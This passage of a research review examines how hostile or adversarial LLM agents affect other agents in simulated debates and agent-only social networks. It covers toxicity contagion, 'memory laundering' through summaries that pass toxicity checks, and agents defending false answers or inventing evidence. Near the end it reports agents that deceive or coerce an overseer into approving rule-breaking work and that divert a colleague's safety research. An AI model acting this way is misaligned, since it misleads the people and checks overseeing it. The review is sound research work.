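On average, the models rebutted more often than the candidates and counterattacked about half as often, but individual models varied widely. GPT-4.1 mini almost never counterattacked, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok did so about a quarter of the time. The candidates counterattacked in 32% of their answers, but with only 97 answers the margin of error is about nine points, so those two models are not clearly different from them. Playing a candidate raised the models' share of rebuttals from 67% to 76%, which widened the gap with the human candidates on that measure.

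Gajewska and colleagues attribute the models' restraint to safety training, which discourages abusive text. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test a model without such training. The restraint may also be weakening, since the newer Gemini and GPT models counterattacked more often than the older ones. The researchers report that counterattacks often contained openly aggressive or toxic language, but they give no figure.

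The labels are somewhat uncertain. A human expert classified the answers together with GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, two of the models under test. Each model's agreement with the expert was about 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The scheme also has no category for ignoring an attack, conceding the point or calming the other side, so the study cannot show how often a model tries to end the quarrel.

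The "defensive loops" that Mangold noticed included attempts to calm the opponent down, though this is an impression from reading the debates, not a count. The loops also fit the high share of rebuttals, because an agent that answers every accusation with evidence spends its turns on the accusations rather than the proposition under debate.

### Measuring a change of tone

To test whether hostility spreads, researchers must separate the hostile agent's own messages from everyone else's. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* does this with matched pairs of simulated Reddit threads that start from posts on a politics forum. The first agent to reply is hostile in one run and constructive in the other. In both runs, the later agents' prompt casts them as engaged users and does not mention hostility.

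The researchers scored every message with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and left out the first responder's messages. Otherwise its insults would raise the average even if nobody reacted to them. Their main measure is the average shift:

Δμ = μ(hostile run) − μ(neutral run)

Here μ is the mean toxicity score of all messages that the first responder did not write. Suppose three later replies score 0.70, 0.09 and 0.02 in the hostile run, and 0.001 each in the neutral run. The means are 0.27 and 0.001, so the shift is about 0.27.

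A second measure deals with memory. In long discussions, many systems give agents a memory summary in place of the full transcript. In this study, the model updated a summary of under 80 words after each message. An operator could score each summary and investigate any that exceed a threshold τ, here 0.5. The sub-threshold propagation gap is the difference in tone that remains when the summary passes this check:

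gap(τ) = E[tox(next message) | tox(summary) < τ, hostile run] − E[tox(next message) | tox(summary) < τ, neutral run]

E stands for the average, and the vertical bar means "given that". A gap above zero means later agents write more toxic messages in the hostile runs even though their summaries pass the check.

The main results come from 200 pairs of runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each thread was a chain of four replies, each answering the one before. The last two columns describe the hostile runs only:

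| What the later agents read | Average shift | Gap at τ = 0.5 | Mean toxicity of the last reply | 95th percentile of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | – | 0.143 | 0.93 |
| Only the message they are answering | 0.166 | – | 0.017 | 0.90 |
| That message and a summary | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.93 |
| Only a summary | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.68 |

### Transcript, summary and habit

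The paper describes three ways hostility persists. The first is through the transcript, where every later agent rereads the hostile message. When the agents could read everything, their messages averaged 0.269 after a hostile first reply and 0.001 after a neutral one. The runs were matched, so this is good evidence that the first responder's hostility caused the difference.

Toxicity scores varied widely around the average of 0.27. The 95th percentile was 0.93, so at least one later message in twenty was extremely toxic. If every message had scored either 0.93 or 0, about 29% would have been abusive. By the last reply, the mean had fallen to 0.143, or to 0.017 when agents read only the message they were answering and could no longer see the original insult.

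The second channel is the summary, which can leave out the insults and still describe a quarrel. The paper gives the example "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". That sentence contains little that a toxicity classifier would flag, but an agent that reads it learns that it is joining a quarrel. In the runs that combined a summary with the message being answered, every summary scored below 0.5 for toxicity, but the next messages averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones. The researchers call this "memory laundering".

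The summary cannot explain all of that gap, because the agent that answered the hostile message also read it in full. The second and third rows of the table show the summary's effect more clearly. With a summary, the average shift hardly changed, but the mean toxicity of the last reply rose from 0.017 to 0.147. The summary thus seems mainly to keep hostility going after the agents can no longer see the insult itself.

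The runs with only a summary should show how much effect a summary has on its own, but their figures are hard to reconcile. All the summaries passed the check, so the condition in the gap formula excluded nothing and the gap should be close to the average shift, but the gap is 0.097 and the shift is 0.012. The 95th percentile supports the larger figure, because if one message in twenty scored at least 0.68, those messages alone would bring the mean to 0.034. Neutral messages in comparable runs averaged only about 0.001. The two measures may cover different messages, or one of the figures may be wrong.

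The threshold has a similar problem. The paper reports that at least 99% of summaries would pass even with a threshold of 0.03, but summaries in the hostile runs averaged 0.085. If all of them scored below 0.5 and 99% scored below 0.03, their average could not exceed 0.035. A stricter check might therefore have caught more of them than the paper suggests.

The summariser was also instructed to include the key points "and tone of the discussion", which would lead it to pass on hostility. A summary of the arguments alone might carry less of it, but the researchers did not test one. The gap was also much smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.015 (standard error 0.008), which is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger safety training. Llama's average shift was still 0.130, so the evidence that hostility spreads in general is stronger than the evidence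 that it spreads through harmless-looking summaries.

The third channel is the model's tendency to match the tone of what it reads. Unlike the other two, it operates only after hostile text has reached the model through the transcript or a summary. To reduce this tendency, the researchers trained Llama on pairs of its own replies, one from the hostile run and one from the neutral run. They showed it the hostile discussion and trained it to prefer the reply from the neutral run. The average shift fell by about half, from 0.130 to 0.061, even though the hostile text was still in the record.

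Hostility spread in all seven reply patterns the study tested, though how strongly depended on who replied to whom. The guard-and-prisoner study seems to conflict with this, and FBK Magazine attributes the toxicity there to the initial conditions rather than to the agents' reactions to each other. But that study's tests looked for changes from one message to the next, and a guard that is abusive throughout produces few such changes. Comparing whole runs with and without a hostile agent avoids this problem.

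### Chirper.ai

Social networks made up only of agents offer far more data than these short threads, but no matched controls. On Chirper.ai, which opened in 2023, people create an agent by writing a description, and the agent then posts and comments on its own. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) examined about 8 million English texts from the site. They counted a text as toxic if its Detoxify score was in the top 10%, and found the same results with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

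Because the platform does not document which posts an agent sees, the researchers counted an agent as exposed only to posts it commented on. Most toxic comments answered toxic posts, although many answered harmless ones. The more posts an agent had answered, the more likely it was to have written a toxic comment, and the likelihood was higher when the posts were toxic. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered alone predicted whether it ever wrote a toxic comment with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes".

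Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that exposure plays a central role in making agents toxic, but their data also fit other explanations. Every comment is another chance to be toxic. If each of an agent's comments has a fixed 5% chance of being toxic, whatever the agent reads, the chance that it has written at least one toxic comment is 40% after ten comments and 92% after fifty. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that reading changes an agent. The prediction has the same weakness, because agents that answer many toxic posts also tend to comment a lot.

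This does not explain why toxic posts were associated with more toxic comments than the same number of harmless posts. But agents choose what to comment on, and an agent whose description inclines it towards crude arguments may look for them. The association could also come from subject matter, since a sexual post may attract sexual comments and the classifier may mark both as toxic even when no agent is hostile.

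The researchers also calculated two rates for each agent:

- induced rate = toxic comments on toxic posts / toxic posts answered
- spontaneous rate = toxic comments on harmless posts / all toxic comments

The spontaneous and induced rates of toxicity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. The researchers infer that some agents mainly react to toxicity while others produce it unprompted. But part of the correlation comes from how the rates are calculated. If an agent's only toxic comment answered a toxic post, its spontaneous rate is 0 and its induced rate is above 0. If the comment answered a harmless post, the spontaneous rate is 1 and the induced rate is 0. Agents like this would produce a negative correlation even if toxic comments occurred at random.

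The agents' instructions explain only some of the toxicity. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to read the agents' descriptions and found that about 68% of the agents that wrote toxic comments had no explicit instruction to do so. Other possible causes are the models' own tendencies, the topics and the choice of posts. Over 80% of the site's content came from two older models, a 34-billion-parameter open model and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

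*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026), a second study of the site, found that 31% of 32,000 agents had posted something toxic. Toxic agents had a slight tendency to follow one another. The assortativity coefficient, which is 0 when agents follow others regardless of toxicity and 1 when they follow only their own kind, was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. The lower figure may not mean that hostility spreads less among agents, because who follows whom may reveal little about what agents read. Coppolillo and colleagues found that follower links did not predict which posts an agent liked or commented on. Hashemi and Macy also call their work descriptive, not causal.

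### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like network for agents, opened in January 2026. Three studies of it reach different conclusions about how agents respond to hostility, although their figures are more similar.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label conflict, meaning open antagonism towards another agent, in a dataset of 3 million comments. Conflict made up 3.6% of the comments under calm posts and 13.7% under hostile ones. It made up 11.1% of later comments when the first comment was calm and 25.9% when the first was hostile. The researchers call conflict contagious. They also report that most hostile comments received no reply, and infer that agents prefer to disengage.

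That inference is doubtful, because agents on Moltbook rarely reply to any comment. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that in 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. They trace much of the agents' behaviour to the site's instruction files, which the agents fetch and follow every 30 minutes. Until about March 2026, the checklist in these files did not include checking for replies to their own posts. An agent that leaves an insult unanswered may therefore never have returned to the conversation.

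Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute toxicity more to the commenters than to the posts they answer. Ten accounts produced 20.5% of all content labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious, which is a good reason to suspect a few persistent offenders. Their other evidence, that only 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts, is less convincing. Only 3.1% of all posts and comments were toxic, so if toxic comments fell at random, roughly that share would be under toxic posts. The much higher share suggests that toxic comments cluster strongly under toxic posts. Topic may account for some of the clustering, since over a third of political content was toxic.

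*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with chance. The researchers classified 1.5 million comments, and the messages they answered, as negative, neutral or positive. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but 53.4% of the replies to negative messages were neutral and 29.7% were negative. The researchers conclude from these replies that agents mainly neutralise negativity.

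Their own baseline suggests otherwise. When they shuffled the replies at random among the messages, 53.7% of the replies to negative messages were neutral, 19.6% were negative and 26.7% were positive. Among the actual replies to negative messages, the neutral share was about the same, but negative replies were ten percentage points more common and positive ones ten points rarer. Agents on Moltbook often reply neutrally whatever they are answering, but when their replies are not neutral, the tone tends to match that of the message. Negative sentiment is also much broader than hostility, including polite complaints about software faults.

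None of the Moltbook studies controls what agents read, so shared topics and a few very active accounts could explain part of the pattern. But the pattern is in the same direction as the result of the paired experiment. Hostile or negative replies are more common after hostile or negative messages, but remain a minority.

### Reasoned replies in a harsher discussion

In the character-attack study, models mostly replied with reasons, while in the paired runs their tone got worse. These findings are compatible because a reply can give reasons in a hostile tone. For example, "I ran a museum for ten years, as you would know if you could read" is a rebuttal that a classifier may also score as toxic.

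A minority of retaliating agents could produce the same rise in average toxicity even if every rebuttal were polite. If 15% of replies were abusive counterattacks scoring 0.9 and the other 85% scored 0.001, the average would be 0.136, close to the 0.141 that GPT-4o mini reached when it had a summary and the message it was answering. The 15% comes from other models in another setting, so the match is only an illustration. Still, a few abusive replies can raise the average a lot when it starts near zero. Scoring the same replies for both argument type and toxicity would show how much of the rise comes from counterattacks and how much from rude rebuttals.

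Differences in the agents' instructions could also explain why hostility spreads in some experiments and not in others. In the experiments by Tsirmpas and colleagues, ordinary agents largely ignored trolls until their own prompts told them to react. The agents in the paired runs were playing engaged users on a political forum, where a sharp answer suits the role. An agent playing a neutral analyst might respond differently to the same insult.

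The toxicity scores in the paired runs do not show whether the agents changed their opinions, since an agent may return an insult without changing its position, or thank its opponent while abandoning it. The agents were also not asked for a joint answer.

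## Whether the other agents' final positions change

In a discussion about a museum's entrance fee, an agent may write "you have convinced me", switch its answer to "drop the fee", and then return to "keep the fee" by the end. Researchers therefore have to distinguish between the agreement an agent voices, any switch of answer during the debate, and its final position. Instructing agents to be critical sharply reduces voiced agreement. Agents arguing for their own opinions seldom end with a different position, but whether insults would change their final positions is largely untested.

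### Five measures of one debate

Qian drew 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions from many countries. The questions have no correct answer, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. The committees consisted of copies of one model, different models from one developer, or models from different developers. Before a member replied, the software gave it a friendly instruction, a hostile one or none, so one debate could include all three. Two-member debates lasted four turns and three-member debates lasted five.

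| What Qian measured | Method | Result across committees |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced agreement | The member labels how far it agrees with the message it is answering | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| Agreement in the text | An outside model rates the reply without seeing the label or the tone | Same rating as the label in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Switched answer | Comparison of the member's chosen option with its previous one (two-member debates) | Different in 4.1–5.2% of turns |
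| Strength of the position | Probability of the option already held, and a rating of the member's earlier statement from 1 to 7 (two open models) | Option stays close to certain; after disagreement, the rating falls by about one point in one model and barely moves in the other |
| Final position | Comparison of the member's first and last chosen options | Same in 92.2–96.6% of cases |

Qian's "hostile" instruction calls for hard criticism rather than insults, and members should agree only when "genuinely convinced after trying hard to refute". In the university debate, one member under this instruction began by calling the other's central claim persuasive, then disputed two of the supporting reasons. The results show what happens when agents argue harder, but provide little evidence about the effects of contempt.

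Qian's results also can't show whether hostile debates move final positions more or less than friendly ones. Qian reports final positions by member, not by tone, and the tone could change at every turn, so few debates can have been hostile from start to finish.

### When members did switch

Members may have rarely switched positions because they had little to disagree about. Without any tone instruction, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered, and an agent has no reason to change its answer when its partner already shares it.

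Qian's counts for two-member debates record how far the partner had just agreed. Members switched positions about 1% of the time after strong agreement. After the partner leaned towards disagreement, they switched in roughly 22% of turns when both used the same model, 21% when they used different models from the same developer, and 11% when the developers differed. Switching was therefore much more common after disagreement than the overall rates suggest, though it still occurred in a minority of turns.

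Most of these switches came from members that also reported strong agreement with the objection. Such members always switched in committees from a single developer, but only 55% did in mixed committees. A switch may also reflect a new reading of the question more than a new view of the issue. One member moved from calling homosexuality "not a moral issue" to calling it "morally acceptable" after its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, though its underlying view hardly changed.

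To test whether opposition causes switching, Qian secretly told one member to argue against the conclusion of the message it was answering. Across 300 such cases in mixed committees, the share of recipients whose replies leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. The share that switched answers rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%, a difference of about four cases. With a sample this small, the true increase could be as large as about five points, but the instructed opposition clearly changed replies far more than answers. Hostile agents are also prompted to oppose, so their arguments may be similarly unlikely to change other agents' answers.

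The probability readings suggest that answers are so stable partly because a model can see its own earlier answer in the discussion. When the open model Qwen3.8-27B had seen only the question, it assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it later chose. Once its own answer was part of the discussion, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, a second open model, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian excluded the question-only readings when measuring the effect of later arguments, and found that effect to be small.

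### A constitution with an opponent in the room

Ricaud and Galushko examined how an adversarial agent affects a joint document, in this case a constitution. In each session, the characters proposed articles independently, commented on the anonymised proposals and made a final argument. A neutral secretary then drafted the constitution for the vote. The adversarial agent, an authoritarian character called the "Hegemon", took part in 20 of the 40 sessions.

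The Hegemon was prominent in the debate and cast 25.4% of its votes against clauses, a larger share than any other character. But it had only one of the six votes, so under majority rule it could not defeat a clause alone. Ricaud and Galushko found no detectable difference in themes between constitutions written with and without the Hegemon, and concluded that it was absent from the text.

They also traced individual clauses, and the results complicate that conclusion. About half of the final text closely resembled an opening proposal. The Hegemon supplied about 7% of the clauses with an identifiable source, compared with around 15% for most other characters. But it attended only half the sessions, so its share in those sessions was probably about 14%, close to that of most other characters. Its proposals seem to have reached the text about as often as theirs, without making the constitutions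 recognisably more authoritarian.

One reason is that the Hegemon was not always an adversary. Two of the six model families, Mistral and Elephant Alpha, could not sustain the role, and their Hegemons made cooperative proposals from the start and voted for every clause. These families account for 6 of the 20 sessions with a Hegemon, which weakens the comparison. A comparison of themes could also miss changes within a theme, such as a weaker version of the same right. The study records what the assembly wrote, but nobody polled the other characters before and after the debate, so it cannot show whether they changed their minds.

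### Answers that change without persuasion

An agent may change its answer for reasons other than persuasion. A language model's output varies from one attempt to the next, and a request to reconsider may itself imply that the first answer was wrong.

In their exam-question experiment, Hao and colleagues had each GPT-4o agent answer again under three separate conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

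| What the agent saw | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the others | 37.0% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Even with full reasoning visible, the rate was less than 14 points higher than with no discussion. An experimenter who recorded only the last row would greatly overestimate the other agents' influence.

In 29.3% of the cases in which an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, it adopted another agent's answer after seeing the others' choices. The researchers call this "strict conformity", but the figure probably still includes some chance variation, because each agent reconsidered alone only once and might have changed its answer on another attempt. In 581 of the 1,923 cases in which an agent changed its answer alone, it kept its original answer when it saw the others' answers. The difference of about 10 points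 between the first two rows is a more cautious estimate of the net effect.

How often models change their answers without discussion also depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when explicitly told to reconsider, compared with 8.8% when neutrally asked to answer again. Repeatedly asking agents during a debate whether they have changed their minds may therefore cause some of the recorded changes.

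Other agents have a clearer effect over many rounds. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents that initially disagreed either debated or reconsidered without one another's input. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that didn't debate, a difference that reconsideration alone can't explain.

### Simulated citizens who move without being pushed

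Agents in policy discussions can change position often while having little influence on one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models play Korean citizens with different backgrounds. Six citizens at a time discussed a question with two possible positions, such as whether to put the environment or economic growth first. The researchers polled each agent before the debate and after each of three rounds, and kept the answers out of the conversation.

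Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides. Yet on six of the seven questions tested, the groups reached similar final positions whether they had started unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. Some groups finished with a majority for a position that nobody had held at the start.

The researchers then repeated the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent could read only its own earlier turns. In five of the six models, the groups ended, on average, in nearly the same place as in the debates. Asking the survey question again, with no speaking in between, changed 16% of answers but left the groups close to an even split. Writing arguments, even without an audience, therefore seems to move agents towards the answer the model already favours. The other agents did have some effect, equivalent to about one agent in every three groups beyond chance, mostly on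 the one question that divided the model's characters from the start.

These agents changed their answers far more often than Qian's, and much of the difference may be due to what each agent could read about its own position. In every model, far fewer agents changed sides when Jang and colleagues restated each agent's starting position in a single line. Qian's agents could always see their initial answers. They were also giving the model's own opinion, whereas a simulated citizen may start with a view that the model doesn't favour and drift away from it.

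In a further test, the researchers gave agents the same argument against their current position and varied only its stated source, which was another participant, an expert, the agent's own previous turn or nobody. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source, so an opponent's argument is less persuasive even when it is polite. When it was attributed to the agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% switched.

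### What agents say and what they answer in private

Agents' public statements can make a group seem more or less influential than it was. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had yielded to a unanimous group and found that they still represented the premise behind their original answer. Strengthening that representation restored the original answer in two Qwen models, but not in Google's Gemma. Counting these agents as persuaded would overstate the group's influence.

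In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that when three of ten agents kept repeating a false claim, the others gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%. The cause was false content rather than hostility, but the result shows that an observer who reads only the transcript can miss changes in the agents' positions. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses public and private answers to estimate how often agents hide disagreement and to predict when a discussion will do better than a vote.

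In most of these experiments, an agent's only memory of the debate is the transcript in its context. Without the transcript, it would answer much as it did before the discussion. Its "final position", even when given privately, is therefore not necessarily a lasting belief.

### Why a hostile agent can still win

Positions rarely change in Qian's committees, yet hostile agents won 61% to 75% of the debates that Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold analysed. These results are compatible because the discussions had different rules:

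| | Debates that hostile agents usually win | Qian's opinion committees |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | A side assigned by the software | The model's own opinion |
| Task | Convince the opponent | Answer the other member's message and report one's own view |
| Meaning of "hostile" | Sarcasm, belittling or open insult | Hard criticism |
| End of the debate | A concession, or a judge's ruling that the agents agree | A fixed number of turns |
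| Result recorded | Who came round to the other side | Whether each member's answer changed |

The stopping rule alone has a large effect on whether any agent switches position. Suppose there is a 5% chance at each turn that an agent switches. A four-turn debate will then include at least one switch 19% of the time. A debate that continues until somebody switches will always include one, after 20 turns on average, and the agent that holds its position longer wins.

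An agent assigned to defend a proposition that the underlying model rejects can also lose the debate simply by returning to the model's usual opinion. The drift among Jang and colleagues' citizens makes this plausible. Such drift could explain why the hostile agents' opponents conceded at all, but it can't by itself explain why hostile agents won more often, because the hostile role was assigned at random. Researchers could check by asking each model for its view of the 64 propositions without giving it a role, then counting how many of the existing concessions moved towards that view.

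The prompts also invite different behaviour. At every turn, Mangold tells debaters that they can admit to having changed their minds, while Qian tells members that their position may remain unchanged. But Mangold also repeats the agent's side and claim each time, which should help the agent keep its position if Jang and colleagues' finding applies. Nobody asked the losing agents privately for their views, so their concessions could reflect persuasion, compliance or the lack of any other way to end the discussion.

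### The missing experiment

The closest existing test is in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026). It reports that neutral and aggressive messages expressing the same stance affected agents differently, which purely numerical models of opinion do not capture. But the agents reacted to one post at a time and could not reply, so the result may not hold in a discussion.

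A fuller experiment would put the same argument to agents in three tones. In the museum debate, the messages might be:

- **Civil:** "Visits rose by a fifth in cities that dropped the fee."
- **Critical:** "Your case leaves out the main evidence: visits rose by a fifth in cities that dropped the fee."
- **Insulting:** "Only a fool would leave out the main evidence: visits rose by a fifth in cities that dropped the fee."

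As in the mock-jury study, the opponent would never concede. It would also need to respond to what the ordinary agent wrote, because ignoring a reply can seem rude. During the debate, one model could write each message civilly and another rewrite it in the assigned tone. Blind raters would check that the versions made the same claims and differed in hostility.

An experiment could show directly how much the rules of a debate affect the agents' final positions. Researchers would poll the ordinary agents privately before the debate, after each turn and at the end, and keep the answers out of the transcript. Half of the agents would argue for their own opinions and half for assigned sides. In each group, some debates would stop after a fixed number of turns and others would run until an agent conceded.

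If *M* is the share of agents whose private answer moves to the opponent's side, the two effects of interest are:

- effect of criticism = *M*(critical) − *M*(civil)
- effect of insult = *M*(insulting) − *M*(critical)

Changes that would have happened anyway should affect all three versions about equally, and so largely cancel out when the versions are compared. To find out whether any version persuades agents, the researchers would also need agents that answer again without a debate and agents that read neutral text of the same length.

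The experiment would be affordable. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% of agents changing position would take about 700 agents per version, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Tsirmpas and colleagues estimated that a discussion among small open models costs half a cent, so comparing all three versions once would cost about $10. Agents answering the same question tend to give similar answers, so the experiment would need more agents than this, spread over many different questions. Testing the combinations of rules would multiply that number.

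If insults made other agents concede more often in public but did not change their private answers, hostile agents would be winning because the others comply without being persuaded. If insults also changed the private answers, that would support the claim that hostile agents are more persuasive. If insults changed neither, hostile agents would more likely be winning ordinary debates because they refuse to concede.

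## Hostile manner compared with false or deceptive argument

A polite agent that argues for a wrong answer can make a group measurably less accurate, but nobody has yet shown that rudeness alone can. Hostile agents won most of the debates described earlier, but those debates were over open questions, so the wins don't show that the group became less accurate. Researchers who study adversarial agents mostly use questions with known answers but seldom vary the agent's tone, so the effects of hostility and false argument can only be compared indirectly.

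### One agent defends a wrong answer

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, ran an early, simple version of the experiment. Three agents answered a multiple-choice question, read one another's reasoning and answered again, for three rounds in all. A majority vote then decided the group's answer. The researchers gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it every round to keep to that answer. They did not tell it to be rude. In the paper's printed example, the adversarial agent works through the options one by one, much as a tutor would, before settling on the wrong one.

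Two measures describe the damage:

- loss of group accuracy: ΔAcc = accuracy of the majority vote in the last round − accuracy in the first round
- agreement with the adversary: ΔAgr = share of the other agents giving the adversary's answer in the last round − share in the first round

Suppose the two ordinary agents answer 100 questions each. If 20 of their 200 answers match the adversary's at first and 90 match at the end, agreement has risen by 35 percentage points, from 10% to 45%. The second measure is needed because accuracy could also fall if agents switched to other wrong answers.

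The researchers used 100 questions from each of four tests, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The table gives the range across the four, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in group accuracy | Change in agreement with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −30 to −20 | +28 to +40 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25 to −12 | +33 to +43 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23 to −9 | +18 to +30 |
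| Yi 1.5 9B | −17 to −9 | +10 to +23 |
| GPT-4o | −6 to +9 | −10 to −5 |

The four weaker models moved towards the wrong answer on every test, while GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, moved away from it. Some of the weaker models' changes may not be due to persuasion, since agents often change their answers when they reconsider. But reconsidering alone would spread answers over several options, and is unlikely to bring 40% more of them to the one the adversary was defending.

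Amayuelas and colleagues also report that an adversary lowers accuracy by 10% to almost 40%. That figure compares groups with and without an adversary, so it includes the harm done by the adversary's own vote. If three honest agents were each right 80% of the time, independently, a majority would be right on 90% of questions. If one were replaced by an agent that is always wrong, both of the others would have to be right, which would happen only 64% of the time, so the group would lose 26 points before anyone changed an answer. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss from the vote is probably smaller. The changes in the table mostly avoid this problem, because the first round already includes the adversary's vote.

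The groups didn't recover even when the debate ran for up to nine rounds. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy from round to round. Warning the models that an adversary might be present helped most of them, but not all. The adversary did more damage when it could choose the most persuasive of several drafts. GPT-3.5's loss on the misconceptions test grew from 26 points to 32, and GPT-4o went from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 5.

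*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2026) found that one coherent, confident and misleading agent lowered accuracy by 10% to 40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. More agents, more rounds and simple warning prompts again gave no reliable protection. When the adversary could look up relevant documents, even poor ones could strengthen the attack by making a flawed argument seem more credible. The figures and conditions are so close to those of the 2024 study that it would be unwise to count the two as independent confirmation.

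### Newer models

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, used newer models and a stricter measure. They took the questions on which every honest agent was right at the start, and counted how often at least one of them was wrong after five rounds:

| Honest agents' model | Questions | No adversary | One adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% |
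| GPT-4.1 | Hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Science | 0.4% | 7.3% |

These figures slightly understate the harm, because a group without an adversary has three honest agents who could go wrong, while a group with an adversary has only two. Even so, the same model was almost unaffected on one subject and clearly affected on another. On the mathematics questions, the adversary misled GPT-4.1 agents in some debates but kept them from abandoning a correct answer in others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

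An adversary also takes a place that a useful agent could fill. Honest agents in all-Llama groups finished with 42% accuracy. When the third agent was GPT-OSS instead, final accuracy was 71% if that agent was honest and 22% if it was adversarial. The 71% may include the honest GPT-OSS agent's own answers, so the fall from 42% to 22% is a safer measure of harm.

### Lost facts and an invented one

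An adversarial agent can also cite evidence that doesn't exist. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with news stories about contested public issues. They broke each article into short facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change a reader's judgement. They then divided the facts among the agents so that the group had all of them but no single agent did. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

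Groups of honest agents lost most of the critical facts even with no adversary present. When every GPT-4.1 agent could read every other agent's messages, the group mentioned 66% of the critical facts after one round, 44% after two and 32% after three. Agents that revised their own messages without reading anyone else's lost only about 19% over three rounds. The facts that survived were more general than the ones that were lost.

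The prompts suggest how this happens. In each round, an agent reads only its own last message and those of the other agents, then writes one paragraph. If every agent leaves out a fact in one round, none of them sees it in the next, even though they are instructed to keep the facts they know.

Suppose one agent in the museum discussion falsely claims that thefts doubled in cities that dropped the entrance fee, and another has police figures showing no change. If the second agent shortens its evidence to "security can be managed", the others have only a vague reassurance to weigh against a specific claim. By the third round, the group may be unable to refute the claim, although one agent had the figures to do so at the start.

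In the malicious-agent test, Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false story based on the article and put it on the opposite side from the other agents, who held true but partial evidence. GPT-4.1 recognised every false story when it had the full article, so the honest agents together had enough evidence to reject them. Yet 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the false story, and 37.4% of the honest agents repeated it in their own conclusions. Of the groups that picked it up early, only 12.6% had dropped it by the end.

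The paper also reports that groups with a malicious agent kept 19.3% of the critical facts, compared with 46.5% without one. The 46.5% figure is doubtful because it matches the paper's result for a separate set of ethical dilemmas, whereas the result for news stories is 32.2%. If 32.2% is the right baseline, the malicious agent reduced the share of critical facts kept by about 13 points instead of 27.

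Across several versions of the test, up to 82.4% of the honest agents switched to the malicious agent's side, but there was no baseline. The researchers had assigned the honest agents their starting side, and in 74% of the news discussions in the main experiments, comparable groups ended with the view that GPT-4.1 gives when asked directly. Some of the agents would therefore probably have switched without any false story. A truthful agent arguing for the same side would have been a useful comparison.

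It is plausible that losing facts leaves room for the false story to spread, but this has not been fully tested. In the experiment, the two happened together. To show that the loss of facts causes the spread, researchers would have to keep the facts in front of some groups and see whether the false story spread less. Instructing agents to be stubborn or open-minded would not test this, because those instructions changed how far agents converged but hardly affected how many facts survived.

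### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, come closest to comparing falsehood with pressure, because they gave agents the same goal and varied the means. In the persuasion condition, the agent could use arguments and framing but could not lie. In the deception condition, it could create false beliefs. In the coercion condition, it could threaten the other agent with penalties and impose them, including harm to the reputation or finances of a named person in the scenario.

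In three of the settings, an agent asked an overseer to approve something that broke the rules: a plan that conflicted with a data-protection policy, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered method. In a fourth, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. Across these four settings, six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6, tried to influence Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini. A fifth setting tested only persuasion. There, the share of runs in which an agent diverted its colleague's safety research rose by 21 percentage points when the agent had a hidden aim.

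The first two columns of figures give the rise in approvals across the three oversight settings, in percentage points. The last two describe the meeting negotiations:

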